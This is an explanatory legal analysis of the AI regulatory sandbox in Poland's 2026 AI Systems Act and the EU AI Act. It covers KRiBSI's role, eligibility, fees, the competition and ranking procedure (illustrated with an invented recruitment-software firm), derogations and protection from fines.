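# The AI regulatory sandbox and innovation measures in Poland's AI Systems Act

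## What the sandbox is, how the bill became law and who runs it

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority lets selected firms develop and test a new product for a limited time under its supervision and guidance. Financial supervisors popularized the idea in the 2010s. In an AI sandbox, a firm brings a system it has not yet put on the market, agrees a test plan with the authority and works through the legal requirements with officials available to help. The firm hopes to learn early what the law will require, and the authority can examine the technology before having to judge it in an inspection or a dispute.

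The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in all member states and requires each to have an AI sandbox. Poland intends to meet that obligation through Chapter 7 of its Act of 3 July 2026 on artificial intelligence systems (the Polish Act), published in Dziennik Ustaw, the official journal of laws, as *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). The sandbox's operator is a new market supervisor, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI, from its Polish initials). KRiBSI is a national body, separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

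### The duty in Article 57

Article 3(55) of the AI Act defines a sandbox as a controlled framework in which providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, where appropriate in real-world conditions, under an agreed plan and for a limited time. The Polish Act adopts this definition by cross-reference.

Article 57(1) requires the competent authorities of every member state to establish at least one sandbox at national level. A state may do this jointly with other states, or join an existing sandbox if that gives its own firms equivalent coverage. It must also give the authority enough resources for the work. Inside the sandbox, the authority must offer guidance and supervision, particularly on risks to fundamental rights, health and safety. Participants receive an exit report when they leave and can ask for written proof of what they did. The authority sends annual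 reports to the EU's AI Office and to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

Under Article 57(9), a sandbox should give firms more legal certainty about how to comply, help authorities share good practice, foster innovation and competitiveness, produce evidence that regulators can learn from, and speed up access to the EU market, especially for small firms and start-ups. Article 91(1) of the Polish Act admits only projects intended to contribute to these aims, so an applicant has to connect its plan to at least one of them.

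The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the deadline for a working sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Poland needed the extra year because most of the Polish Act came into force only on 11 August 2026, nine days after the original deadline. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the AI Act permits only under its strictest conditions. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. If the sandbox opened on the last permitted day, early participants would be preparing for requirements that start to apply four months later at the earliest.

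Article 58 of the AI Act obliges the European Commission to adopt implementing acts with common principles on eligibility, selection, participation and exit, so that sandboxes do not differ too much between countries. Article 91(4) of the Polish Act brings "other obligations" from these implementing acts into the scope of the Polish sandbox. It cites them without a number or date, so the Polish text works whether or not the Commission had adopted any by July 2026. However, firms cannot find all the conditions in the Polish Act alone, and KRiBSI will have to check its own competition rules against whatever EU act is in force when it writes them.

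### From consultation to publication

Before it had a draft bill, the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an open consultation from 2 to 23 April 2024. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, *Uzasadnienie*, a clear majority of respondents wanted a new supervisory authority. Consultation on the bill ran from 16 October to 15 November 2024. A revised draft followed on 11 February 2025, with further drafts later that year. The government adopted the bill on 31 March 2026. According to the trade magazine IT w Administracji, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, held the first reading on 29 April. The Sejm passed the bill on 11 June, and the Senate adopted 25 amendments on 25 June. President Karol Nawrocki signed the Act on 24 July, and it appeared in the journal of laws on 27 July as item 1003.

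The sandbox does not seem to have been part of the original plan. The best evidence is the general part of the memorandum, where the list of AI Act chapters that the bill puts into effect (I, II, section 4 of III, V, VII, IX and XI) omits Chapter VI, which contains Articles 57 and 58. The ministry also lists the establishment of sandboxes among the matters it plans to regulate in later legislation. Yet the bill that the Sejm passed had a complete sandbox procedure, from the competition for places to the final report. This part of the memorandum probably dates from when the ministry wanted to cover only the duties already in force by 2 August 2025, and it stayed in place after the bill had grown. Earlier drafts did define the term "regulatory sandbox", but the definition alone does not show that the ministry was already planning a procedure.

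It is harder to tell whether the consultation prompted the sandbox chapter. The memorandum's opening pages attribute the bill's support for innovation to the AI Act, which lists such support among its purposes, and single out small firms and start-ups for help. That is reason enough to include the chapter even if no respondent asked for it, though the consultation may also have contributed.

Parliament then left the substance of the sandbox alone. Of the 25 amendments in Senat's *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), three concern it, and all three repair drafting faults:

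- The article on appeals used two different names for the team that reviews rejected applications, as if there were two teams. The Senate settled on one.
- A wrong cross-reference tied the decision that admits a participant to the paragraph on joint sandboxes, when the drafters meant the ordinary national one.
- Former participants pay no fee for an individual opinion, KRiBSI's binding written answer on how the law applies to one applicant's case. The bill nevertheless allowed KRiBSI to demand proof of payment from them.

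The published Act contains all three corrections. Another amendment deleted a superfluous article on asset declarations, so the sandbox chapter, which began at Article 92 in the bill, begins at Article 91 in the Act. Commentary from before July 2026 may use the bill's numbering.

The sandbox chapter of the Act and the provisions that create KRiBSI have applied since 11 August 2026. The rules on individual opinions, inspections, complaints and fines took effect at the end of October.

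### KRiBSI as operator

*Uzasadnienie*, the ministry's memorandum, gives three reasons for not assigning the sandbox to an existing office. First, no Polish institution combined the expertise that the AI Act demands, from data processing and cybersecurity to fundamental rights. Second, dividing the work among several regulators would have meant paying for the same expertise in each of them, and they would have competed for a small pool of specialists. Third, the minister could not be the supervisor, because the AI Act requires an authority independent of the government administration. The memorandum also cites Spain, which had already chosen a specialised new body.

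KRiBSI has seven members. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody may hold the post for more than two terms. The chair picks two deputies through open recruitment. Four regulators name one member each: the head of the competition and consumer office, the Financial Supervision Authority, the National Broadcasting Council and the head of the telecoms office. These four members are not paid for this work. The Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) has no seat, although it advises on personal data in the sandbox. The medicines and medical devices office has no seat either, so a hospital-software firm may find no voting member from its sector. The chair can invite outside authorities and experts to meetings, but only as advisers.

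Under the voting rules in Dziennik Ustaw, KRiBSI's members decide by simple majority in an open vote, at a meeting or by correspondence, with at least five of them taking part. The chair, or a deputy designated by the chair, breaks ties. Until the chair has filled the deputy posts, KRiBSI has exactly five members, so a single absence is enough to block a resolution. This affects applicants because KRiBSI has to approve the ranking list of applications and issue a formal decision for each participant.

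KRiBSI has no office of its own. Under Article 43, the Ministry of Digital Affairs provides its administrative support through a dedicated unit. KRiBSI may authorise the unit's staff to carry out tasks in its name, including running the sandbox but not ruling on infringements, and the Act declares them independent when they do so. Ministry employees will therefore normally handle the daily work of answering participants' questions and following their tests, while KRiBSI's members vote on admission.

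It is debatable how far this arrangement fits the ministry's own argument that a minister cannot supervise AI because the supervisor must be independent of government. *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), in the daily Rzeczpospolita, reported that representatives of civil society organisations asked about the regulator's independence at the Senate hearing of the candidate for chair on 15 September 2026. The Act does contain real safeguards. The Sejm can dismiss the chair only on grounds from a closed list, such as a criminal conviction or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules, and neither the chair nor the deputies may belong to a political party. The ministry unit's employees may not hold shares in firms that KRiBSI supervises. For a private firm in the sandbox, the problem is therefore perhaps more one of appearance than of actual risk. The arrangement is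 more awkward when the applicant is part of the government, because ministry staff would then be guiding and checking a project of the same administration.

Money is the tighter constraint. Article 126 caps state budget spending under the whole Act at PLN 9.30 million in 2026 and PLN 23.74 million in 2027, rising slowly to PLN 29.68 million in 2035. The ten-year total is just under PLN 248 million. The sandbox has no separate budget line and shares this money with inspections, complaints, individual opinions and public education. If spending is at risk of exceeding the limit, the chair must cut the cost of the tasks. Some tasks are hard to cut, since complaints arrive regardless of KRiBSI's staffing. The sandbox is easier to shrink. KRiBSI can do this through Article 91(4), which requires it to limit the number of people the projects may affect at one time and to consider its own organisational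 capacity, among other factors, when setting that limit.

The Act also allows, but does not require, KRiBSI to provide technical facilities for testing and the minister to supply the infrastructure for them.

### Joint sandboxes

Article 91(2) allows KRiBSI to establish a sandbox jointly with another Polish market surveillance authority or public administration body, the market surveillance authority of another member state, or, if the sandbox operates at EU level, the European AI Office. KRiBSI establishes each joint sandbox by formal decision.

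A sandbox run jointly with another Polish authority could make up for the gaps in KRiBSI's membership. A maker of diagnostic software has to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act, but a sandbox run by KRiBSI alone gives it answers only on the AI Act. If the medicines and medical devices office were a co-organiser, the firm could get answers on both laws through the same process. A sandbox shared with another country would suit a firm that wants to sell in both markets, and it can also count towards a state's duty to have a sandbox under Article 57(1) of the AI Act.

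Chapter 7 has no further rules on joint sandboxes, so KRiBSI and its partner would have to agree, for each one, on who selects the participants, how to divide the costs, and what happens if they disagree about a project. A new authority with a small budget is unlikely to start with a joint sandbox.

### How far the set-up has got

The Act gave the Sejm two months from its entry into force to appoint the first chair with the Senate's consent, and gave the chair three months to call the first meeting. The Senate had thought this risky because a late choice by the Sejm might leave the Senate no time to consider the candidate, and without a chair nobody could call the meeting. It proposed a separate period for each step, but the published Act keeps the original deadlines.

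The appointment went quickly, helped by a lack of competition. Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* on 11 September that Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department in the Ministry of Digital Affairs, was the only candidate so far. The Sejm appointed her on 18 September, so the first chair comes from the ministry that also houses KRiBSI's staff. By the end of the month, the press was interviewing her as chair.

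At the Senate hearing Krzypkowska called sandboxes "really a priority" for her, on the technical side as much as the legal one. She wanted businesses and public bodies to have secure environments for testing and access to technical skills that small and medium-sized firms often lack. Her priorities for the first inspections were systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs. On the day of her appointment, Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported that she wanted KRiBSI to deal first with the labelling of deepfakes. With PLN 23.74 million for 2027, KRiBSI will have to divide the same staff among these plans.

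By early November 2026, KRiBSI (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji) had posted news on its website about its first meeting, new online services and recruitment for its advisory council. The site's services menu had entries for individual opinions and complaints, but not for the sandbox.

Work on the technical base had begun earlier and elsewhere. In August the Digital Poland Projects Centre (CPPC), a public agency that runs digital funding programmes, opened a call worth PLN 35 million for a central sandbox portal and a secure test environment. The sum is almost one and a half times the spending limit for the entire Act in 2027. As Do Rzeczy's *Polska piaskownica AI. Ogłoszono nabór* (2026) relayed the ministry's announcement, applicants will be able to apply online, and the operator will get tools for handling applications and for reporting to the European Commission.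 The portal is to have two tracks:

| Track | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Businesses, central and local government, especially with high-risk systems | Expert help in complying with the AI Act |
| Technological | Central and local government only | A test environment on the infrastructure of Poland's AI factories, with Polish language models and ready-made components |

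The second row is hard to reconcile with what Krzypkowska told the Senate a month later. The announcement promises in general terms that firms will also test safely on shared infrastructure, but its description of the tracks assigns the computing environment to public administration and offers start-ups advice. Unless the design changes, the equipment needed to keep the chair's promise to small firms will have to come from elsewhere.

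Do Rzeczy's report gives no completion date for the portal and no conditions for bidders. KRiBSI does not strictly need the portal to start, because the Act lets it decide how firms submit applications and makes technical facilities optional. It could run a first round with a notice on its website and a mailbox, and Poland may meet the 2 August 2027 deadline this way if the portal is late.

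## Applying for a place: eligibility, fees and selection

KRiBSI fills the sandbox through competitions. A firm has to wait for a notice, submit an offer by the deadline and score enough points. The Polish Act does not set how often KRiBSI must hold a competition, so a firm that misses one cannot know when the next will be.

### The first competition and likely demand

On the day the Act appeared in the Journal of Laws, deputy minister Dariusz Standerski promised a sandbox within three to four months, according to Bankier.pl's *AI pod kontrolą państwa. Powstanie pierwsza taka piaskownica regulacyjna w UE* (2026). That meant a start between late October and late November 2026. In early November, the homepage of the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji still showed no competition for sandbox places.

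The best evidence on demand is *Piaskownice regulacyjne w obszarze AI* (2026), a study by Centralny Ośrodek Informatyki, the state IT centre that works for the Ministry of Digital Affairs. In February 2026, 229 people from firms answered an online questionnaire, and researchers interviewed 11 of them in March. The centre calls the sample unrepresentative. The questionnaire spread mainly through the ministry's social media and its AI working groups, so firms that follow AI policy probably answered more often than others. Even so, 45% of respondents had never heard of regulatory sandboxes and another 38% knew only the name. The remaining 17% said they knew the idea well, but the interviews suggest that this overstates their knowledge. Four of the 11 interviewees had a fair grasp of the concept, and none had taken part in a sandbox.

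After reading a short definition, 77% of respondents called the sandbox useful for companies that supply AI. Among the 132 respondents whose firms make AI, 45% wanted to take part, 8% did not and 46% could not say. Interest was higher among small and medium-sized firms (55%) than large ones (34%), though each group had only about 60 respondents. All of them answered before the Act existed, so they could not take its actual terms into account. The roughly 60 interested firms suggest that a first round would attract applicants, but one survey is not enough to predict how many.

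Among interested firms, 68% wanted to be sure that their system was lawful and ethical, and 67% wanted to test it in a safe environment. Only 37% named protection from penalties. Among AI makers, only 12% to 15%, depending on company size, classed their system as high-risk, while 43% to 44% were not yet sure how to class it. Many applicants would therefore want advice more than a derogation (KRiBSI's consent not to apply certain AI Act requirements), because those requirements mostly concern high-risk systems.

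Some interviewees hoped for a much quicker sandbox than the Act provides. One compared it to a data protection audit that takes two or three days at most, whereas Article 91(7) sets the sandbox's duration at six to twelve months. Others feared an application process like the one for public grants, and the Act's competition, with its panel and points ranking, looks much like that process.

### Who may apply

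Article 91(1) opens the sandbox to the groups in Article 2(1)(a)–(c) and (e) of the AI Act:

- providers, which develop an AI system or a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and supply it in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based;
- deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work;
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if people use the system's output in the EU;
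- manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their own product and under their own name.

Importers, distributors and the authorised representatives that act in the EU for foreign providers cannot apply. They are excluded because they mainly check and pass on documents that the provider has written, while a sandbox project is about designing and testing the system itself. A Polish distributor of a foreign recruitment tool would have to persuade the provider to apply or put its own name on the tool. If the tool is a high-risk system, putting its name on it would make the distributor the provider, with all the provider's duties.

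Admitting deployers goes further than Article 57 of the AI Act, which is written for providers and prospective providers. The Polish wording covers start-ups without a finished product less clearly, because Article 2(1)(a) refers to providers that place systems on the market. However, KRiBSI will almost certainly admit them, since the Polish Act borrows the AI Act's definition of a sandbox, which includes prospective providers, and a sandbox would have little purpose without them.

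Article 2 of the Polish Act also excludes national defence projects, the work of the intelligence services, and academic research that involves no testing in real-world conditions. A university team can therefore come under the Act once it wants to test its system outside the laboratory.

### The notice and the project plan

KRiBSI has to publish each notice in its online public information bulletin. Under Article 94(2), the notice must contain at least:

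- the subject of the competition;
- the deadline, place and method for submitting offers;
- a list of the required documents, including a project plan;
- the criteria for assessing offers;
- the date on which KRiBSI will announce the results.

Article 94(3) then lists six parts of the project plan. To see what they involve, take an invented company, Sitko, with 18 employees in Wrocław. Its software ranks job applications for employers, which makes it a high-risk system. Two employers have agreed to try it. Suppose KRiBSI publishes a notice on 1 February 2027 and accepts offers until 15 March. Sitko's plan might look like this:

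| Part of the plan | Sitko's entry |
|---|---|
| Testing schedule | May to October 2027: two months on old applications, then four months in live recruitment |
| Aims | Find out whether the ranking disadvantages women or older candidates, and what documentation the AI Act will require |
| AI Act requirements applied during testing | Human oversight, record-keeping and data quality, as if they already applied |
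| Personal data | Which data Sitko receives from the employers, on what legal basis, and when it deletes them |
| Risk management | Weekly comparison of shortlists by sex and age, with a threshold for stopping the test |
| Real-world testing conditions | A recruiter reads every application; at most 600 candidates in the test at one time |

Sitko asks KRiBSI for support but not a derogation. The requirements for recruitment systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a derogation would exempt it from little during its test. A later applicant, or one with a longer test, would have more reason to ask for both.

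The six parts do not require Sitko to consult the people on whom it tests the software. A trade union, NSZZ, had made a related demand about AI at work in general. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, the ministry's table of comments and replies from a repeat round of opinions on the bill, records that NSZZ wanted employers and unions to assess together the effects of AI on pay, working conditions and equality before employers introduced it. The ministry replied that it would consider rules on high-risk systems separately, if legislation proved necessary before August 2026. The published list of plan contents does not include such an assessment, but the Act sets only a minimum, so KRiBSI could ask for one through the notice.

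### What a place costs

Article 93 makes participation free for SMEs as defined in Poland's Entrepreneurs' Law, broadly firms with fewer than 250 employees that also stay under a financial ceiling. For everyone else, the Act caps the fee at a multiple of the monthly minimum wage, which is PLN 4,806 gross in 2026.

| Applicant | Maximum fee | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SME | None | PLN 0 |
| Local government | Twice the minimum wage | PLN 9,612 |
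| Any other applicant | Four times the minimum wage | PLN 19,224 |

The maximum rises with the minimum wage, so a round in 2027 would use that year's figure. Besides large companies, the last row covers ministries and foundations that run no business, and either could pay twice as much as a city.

The minister sets the actual fees by regulation, taking into account the type of participant, the scope of the sandbox and the need to run it properly. Biskupski (2026) reported in *Piaskownica regulacyjna* on 8 September that a draft regulation existed. The regulation can set fees only for paying participants, up to the maximum. It cannot introduce a fee for Sitko, whose place is free under the Act.

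Free entry for small firms matches the advice of Centralny Ośrodek Informatyki, which called it a necessary condition because any fee would be a serious barrier for innovators who do not yet have customers. For a large company, PLN 19,224 is probably minor compared with the staff time needed for months of testing. The fees will not finance the sandbox, since fifty participants paying the maximum would bring in PLN 961,200, about 4% of the Act's total spending limit for 2027.

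### The panel and the ranking

KRiBSI appoints a competition panel, which checks the offers against the AI Act and the Polish Act, writes an assessment report and drafts a ranking list. KRiBSI approves both documents and publishes them in its bulletin. Article 95 has no rules on the size of the panel or its members' qualifications.

This gap relates to one of the interviewees' main worries. Several doubted that the people assessing applications, such as lawyers without technical knowledge, would understand modern AI. According to the table from Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the medicines and medical devices office raised a similar concern about supervision in general, warning that the new authority's staff might struggle to understand a particular medical device when the AI documentation was part of the device's own file. The ministry answered that it had reduced the number of KRiBSI's members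 and would analyse medical AI separately, which did not really address the objection. The Act does require KRiBSI to cooperate with the office, and Article 95 does not prevent it from putting outside specialists on the panel, which would be the obvious choice for a diagnostic tool.

In the same round, the Head of the Civil Service wanted KRiBSI's staff to be civil servants hired through open recruitment. The ministry refused, citing the shortage of specialists and its wish to follow market hiring practice more closely. At that point the bill provided for a separate office, but the Act gives the work to a ministry unit, so the hiring freedom the ministry was defending may have shrunk.

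Publishing the assessment report lets losing firms see how the panel reached its scores, but it could also reveal confidential details of applicants' unreleased products. Article 17 requires KRiBSI to remove trade secrets before it publishes an individual opinion. Article 95 doesn't include this requirement for assessment reports. General rules on business secrets should still protect applicants, but a cautious firm will mark the confidential parts of its offer.

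### How the user cap rations places

KRiBSI limits the total number of users and others whom all the projects may affect at one time, but the Act does not set a number of places. Under Article 95(4), KRiBSI admits applicants in ranking order until it reaches that limit. A project that affects many people therefore uses more of the limit than one that affects few.

Suppose the limit is 10,000 people and the ranking, published on 12 April 2027, looks like this:

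| Rank | Applicant | Points | People affected at one time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large bank, customer assistant | 91 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | City, information on benefits | 88 | 2,500 | 8,500 |
| 3 | Large insurer, sorting of claims | 84 | 1,200 | 9,700 |
| 4 | Sitko, recruitment screening | 82 | 600 | 10,300 |
| 5 | Start-up testing on synthetic data | 75 | 0 | 10,300 |

The first three applicants fit and leave room for 300 people, but Sitko needs 600. The Act does not specify how KRiBSI should proceed. KRiBSI might close the list, or pass over Sitko and take the start-up, whose project affects nobody. It might also admit Sitko with 300 candidates under Article 97(1), which lets it set a separate limit for each project. The notice should state which method KRiBSI will use, because otherwise applicants cannot tell how large a test to propose. If the limit had been five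 firms, all the applicants would have got in, whatever the size of the bank's test.

Counting people makes sense as a way to limit harm if a test goes wrong, but it is a poor measure of officials' workload. The start-up uses none of the limit, yet officials must still read its documents and answer its questions, perhaps as many as the bank's. Even if KRiBSI sets the limit with its own capacity in mind, the limit cannot restrict the number of projects without users. If many firms apply at that early stage, KRiBSI will have to control its workload in another way, for example by narrowing the subject of the competition or requiring a minimum score.

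### Do small firms get priority?

Article 62(1)(a) of the AI Act requires member states to give SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU priority access to sandboxes, as long as they meet the eligibility conditions and selection criteria. The Polish Act adopts the location condition in Article 95(5), which admits applicants without a seat or branch in the EU only after the list of other applicants is exhausted and if there is room under the user cap. A non-EU firm can avoid this restriction by opening a branch in any EU country.

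On its own, the ranking does not meet the requirements of Article 62 because it ignores company size. Among EU applicants only points count, so a bank can take 60% of the capacity ahead of an 18-person company. Free participation does not solve this, as it helps only those who have already won a place. KRiBSI would have to add the priority for smaller companies through the scoring criteria, which these articles leave it to set.

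A bonus for SMEs is the simplest method. With ten extra points, Sitko would have 92 and move to first place. The bank and the city would still fit, bringing the total to 9,100, and the start-up would overtake the insurer. Admitting the insurer would then exceed the user cap by 300 people. However, a bonus helps only when scores are close. If Sitko had trailed the bank by 20 points, a ten-point bonus would still have left it behind. A competition open only to SMEs would give them something closer to real priority. Reserving part of the user cap for them within a general competition is legally riskier, because Article 95(4) requires admission strictly by points.

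### Appeals and the decision

An applicant has seven days from the publication of the ranking to appeal to KRiBSI, so Sitko has until 19 April. KRiBSI must decide within seven days after the filing period ends, in this case by 26 April. An appeal panel with different members from the first reviews the original offer and any new facts or legal circumstances that could affect the result. KRiBSI approves the outcome, as it did the original ranking, so the appeal is not fully independent.

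Sitko tells the panel that one of its two employers has withdrawn and that the test will now involve 300 candidates. This is arguably either a new fact or a late change to the offer, and a competitor might well object. If the panel accepts this information, it prepares annexes to the assessment report and the ranking, and KRiBSI approves and publishes them.

KRiBSI must then issue its formal decisions without delay. Under Article 96(7), this duty begins when the filing period ends without an appeal or when annexes are published. The article does not cover an appeal that KRiBSI rejects without reassessing any offers, though KRiBSI would presumably still issue its decisions. A single appeal can delay the decisions for everyone, but only by about a week under these deadlines. Articles 93–97 provide no further step for a firm that loses its appeal. Because KRiBSI issues decisions only to the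 firms it selects, it is unclear what the losing firm could challenge in court.

Sitko receives its decision on 28 April 2027, twelve weeks after the notice. Apart from the two seven-day periods, KRiBSI controls the timing, and a slow assessment could easily add months. When KRiBSI admits a project, it sets the project's scope and user limit. If it grants a derogation, it has seven days to inform the European Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board that it has established the sandbox. Sitko can start in May and finish its six months of testing about a month before the rules for recruitment systems begin to apply.

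## Testing in the sandbox: exemptions, protection from fines and duties

KRiBSI's decision of 28 April 2027 admits Sitko to the sandbox and determines what help it gets. Under Article 91(1), KRiBSI can consent to a derogation from listed AI Act requirements, to support in complying with the AI Act, or to both, since the Polish *lub* is an inclusive "or". Each consent covers only what the project needs.

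### Support and derogations

Chapter 7 does not define support, so its meaning has to be taken from Article 57 of the AI Act. Besides giving guidance on risks, KRiBSI must explain what it expects and examine whether the participant's countermeasures work. Sitko might show officials a draft of its technical documentation, or ask whether a recruiter who reads every application provides enough human oversight. The Polish Act does not require KRiBSI to answer such questions in writing or by a deadline. Sitko should still ask for written answers, because its protection from fines depends on following KRiBSI's guidance.

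For derogations, Article 91(3), as published in Dziennik Ustaw, lists 14 items, all of them requirements for high-risk systems:

| Group | Listed items | What a participant could leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Documentation of the risk management system | The written record of risks and countermeasures |
| Data | Training, validation and test data sets | Checks that the data are representative and examined for bias |
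| Documentation | Technical documentation, instructions for use, provider's details on the product, quality management system, storage of documents | The technical file, the user manual and the internal procedures behind them |
| Logging | Automatic recording of events, storage of the logs | Building in a log and keeping its contents |
| Conformity assessment | The assessment itself, the EU declaration of conformity | The formal check before sale and the signed statement that follows it |
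| CE marking | CE marking | The mark on the product or its documents |
| Registration | Entry in the EU database | Registering the provider and the system |
| Monitoring | Post-market monitoring | A plan for collecting data on how the system performs after sale |

The item on risk management covers "documentation", so a participant might be exempt from the documentation but still have to manage the risks. This makes little practical difference, since every project plan must contain risk management procedures.

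The list does not include human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity or the reporting of serious incidents. It also leaves out the bans on certain AI practices and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. It does little for deployers, although the Polish Act admits them to the sandbox. The only deployer duty it includes is the one that obliges public bodies to register their use of a high-risk system, so Sitko's two employers would not benefit from it.

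### Why early projects have little to waive

Since the Digital Omnibus postponed the listed requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, a project that ends earlier needs no exemption from them:

| Project | Test period | Listed requirements in force during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sitko, 6 months | May to October 2027 | None |
| Another recruitment tool, 12 months | May 2027 to April 2028 | For the last five months |
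| Diagnostic software in a medical device, 12 months | August 2027 to July 2028 | None |

A later start only partly changes this. Conformity assessment, CE marking and registration apply to systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service. Under Article 3(57) of the AI Act, real-world testing counts as neither if it meets the conditions for testing inside or outside a sandbox. A firm that only tests would therefore not need a derogation from these duties in 2029 either. The derogation would be more useful to a firm whose test overlaps with ordinary use, such as one that offers paying customers a changed version of a product they already have. KRiBSI might well refuse such a project, because the sandbox under the AI Act is meant for systems not yet on the market.

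### Protection from fines

Most participants will probably benefit more from Article 57(12) of the AI Act, which does not depend on a derogation. It bars authorities from fining a prospective provider for infringing the AI Act if the provider keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For a firm of Sitko's size, the maximum fine for most breaches of a provider's duties is the lower of EUR 15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

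Suppose Sitko adds a chat assistant to its test, with KRiBSI's approval, and follows written advice on how to tell candidates that they are talking to a machine. If the advice turns out to be wrong, KRiBSI cannot fine Sitko for following it. But if Sitko lets the employers test the software on 900 candidates at once instead of the agreed 600, it is no longer following the plan and can no longer count on the protection.

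The term "prospective provider" fits Sitko, which has not launched its product, much better than it fits a city testing a system it has bought. The Polish Act lets the city into the sandbox as a deployer, but it can't change who benefits from the EU rule. A deployer should therefore not assume that taking part in the sandbox makes it immune from fines.

The protection covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance. KRiBSI's opinion on a data protection question would not be enough.

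Participants also remain liable for harm to third parties under ordinary EU and national law. A candidate ranked unfairly low could sue for compensation, and KRiBSI's consent would not defeat the claim. A derogation that let the firm keep no logs could even weaken its position in court, because the firm would have less evidence of what its system did.

Chapter 7 does not restate any of this and mentions Article 57(12) only in a cross-reference in the article on UODO, so participants have to rely on the EU text, which applies directly. If they lose that protection, Polish law offers a weaker fallback, because Article 110 excludes the general power in the Code of Administrative Procedure to waive a fine and settle for a caution. The Senat confirmed in its reasons for the June 2026 amendments that lawmakers intended this exclusion.

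A participant that departed slightly from its plan could still try to negotiate a settlement with KRiBSI. According to *Uzasadnienie*, a settlement can reduce a fine by 20% to 70%, or by 30% to 90% if the firm disclosed the infringement itself. In exceptional cases, KRiBSI can drop the sanction.

### Can KRiBSI waive an EU regulation?

The AI Act applies directly, so a national authority can exempt a firm from it only if EU law gives the authority that power. Article 57 does not expressly do so.

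Two other provisions suggest that the omission was deliberate. Article 46 lets a national authority authorise a high-risk system before its conformity assessment, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, and the European Commission can object. Lawmakers could have written a similar power for sandboxes if they had wanted one. Article 57(12) protects against fines for "infringements of this Regulation", and there would be nothing to infringe if the authority had already lifted the requirement.

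The best counterargument is Article 57(11), which directs authorities to use their discretion, within the limits of the law, to support innovation when they apply that law to a sandbox project. This discretion can justify accepting simpler documentation or inspecting less often, but it is a weak basis for removing a documentation duty entirely.

In *Uzasadnienie*, its memorandum on the bill, the government said the bill carries out the member states' duty to lay down rules for the sandbox. It treated setting the conditions for derogations from some technical and procedural requirements as part of that duty, but gave no source for a duty, or even a right, to grant derogations.

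Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the digital affairs ministry, had taken a stricter line during consultation. PARP, the state agency for enterprise development, wanted the bill to spell out what firms would gain from testing in a sandbox. The ministry replied that the sandbox provisions could not go beyond the AI Act, and that the European Commission's implementing act would settle some of the details. An implementing act cannot add an exemption that the AI Act lacks, so it gives the derogation little support.

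The ministry's table contains eleven comments on the sandbox articles, and none challenged the power to grant derogations. They dealt with fees, children, confidentiality and the role of other regulators. The ministry marked only one as accepted, a correction to a wrong cross-reference. The lack of objections is only weak evidence that the power is lawful, because the commenters were responding to the draft of February 2025, which the ministry later reworked, and most were defending the interests of a particular group.

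The derogation is therefore probably incompatible with the AI Act if it means that a requirement stops applying. It is easier to defend as a supervisory promise by KRiBSI, written into the participant's terms, not to enforce a listed requirement during the test. Article 57(12) would then protect the participant from fines for following the agreed terms, even if a court later set the derogation aside. The promise would not bind a court hearing a damages claim or an authority in another member state. A later applicant that wants a derogation should keep enough records to meet the requirement once the project ends.

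### Personal data and UODO

Sitko plans to spend its first two months testing on old job applications. Candidates submitted them for particular vacancies, so Sitko and the employers need a legal basis for using them again. The AI Act has a special rule on reusing personal data in sandboxes, but it covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, transport and public services. Recruitment for private employers is not one of those fields, so the ordinary rules of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply.

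Under Article 92, UODO's president gives KRiBSI or participants opinions on what UODO expects of data processing in the sandbox. UODO keeps its full power to investigate and fine. The cross-reference to Article 57(12) suggests that lawmakers saw these opinions as a route to protection from GDPR fines, but for that protection the AI Act requires UODO to be actively involved in supervision as well as to give guidance. A single opinion at the start may not be enough, so Sitko should ask UODO to follow the test too.

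Mirosław Wróblewski, UODO's president, complained to the Sejm in April 2026 that the bill still did not settle how UODO and KRiBSI would cooperate. He wanted the statute to set the form and scope of cooperation and the procedure for exchanging information, partly to avoid disputes over jurisdiction. In his view, a new clause in the data protection act, under which UODO "cooperates" with KRiBSI, only repeated a duty the AI Act already imposed. He also asked for the right to submit a reasoned position on data protection that KRiBSI would have to take into account in its decisions. He was satisfied that UODO can attend KRiBSI's meetings without a vote, which keeps it informed and independent.

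Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji had already shown little interest in detailed rules. When the employers' organisation Pracodawcy RP asked it to define UODO's powers over AI, the ministry answered that it wanted to keep UODO's responsibility for the GDPR separate from KRiBSI's for the AI Act. It also rejected the broadcasting council's proposal to let the council, UODO and two other regulators run their own sandboxes.

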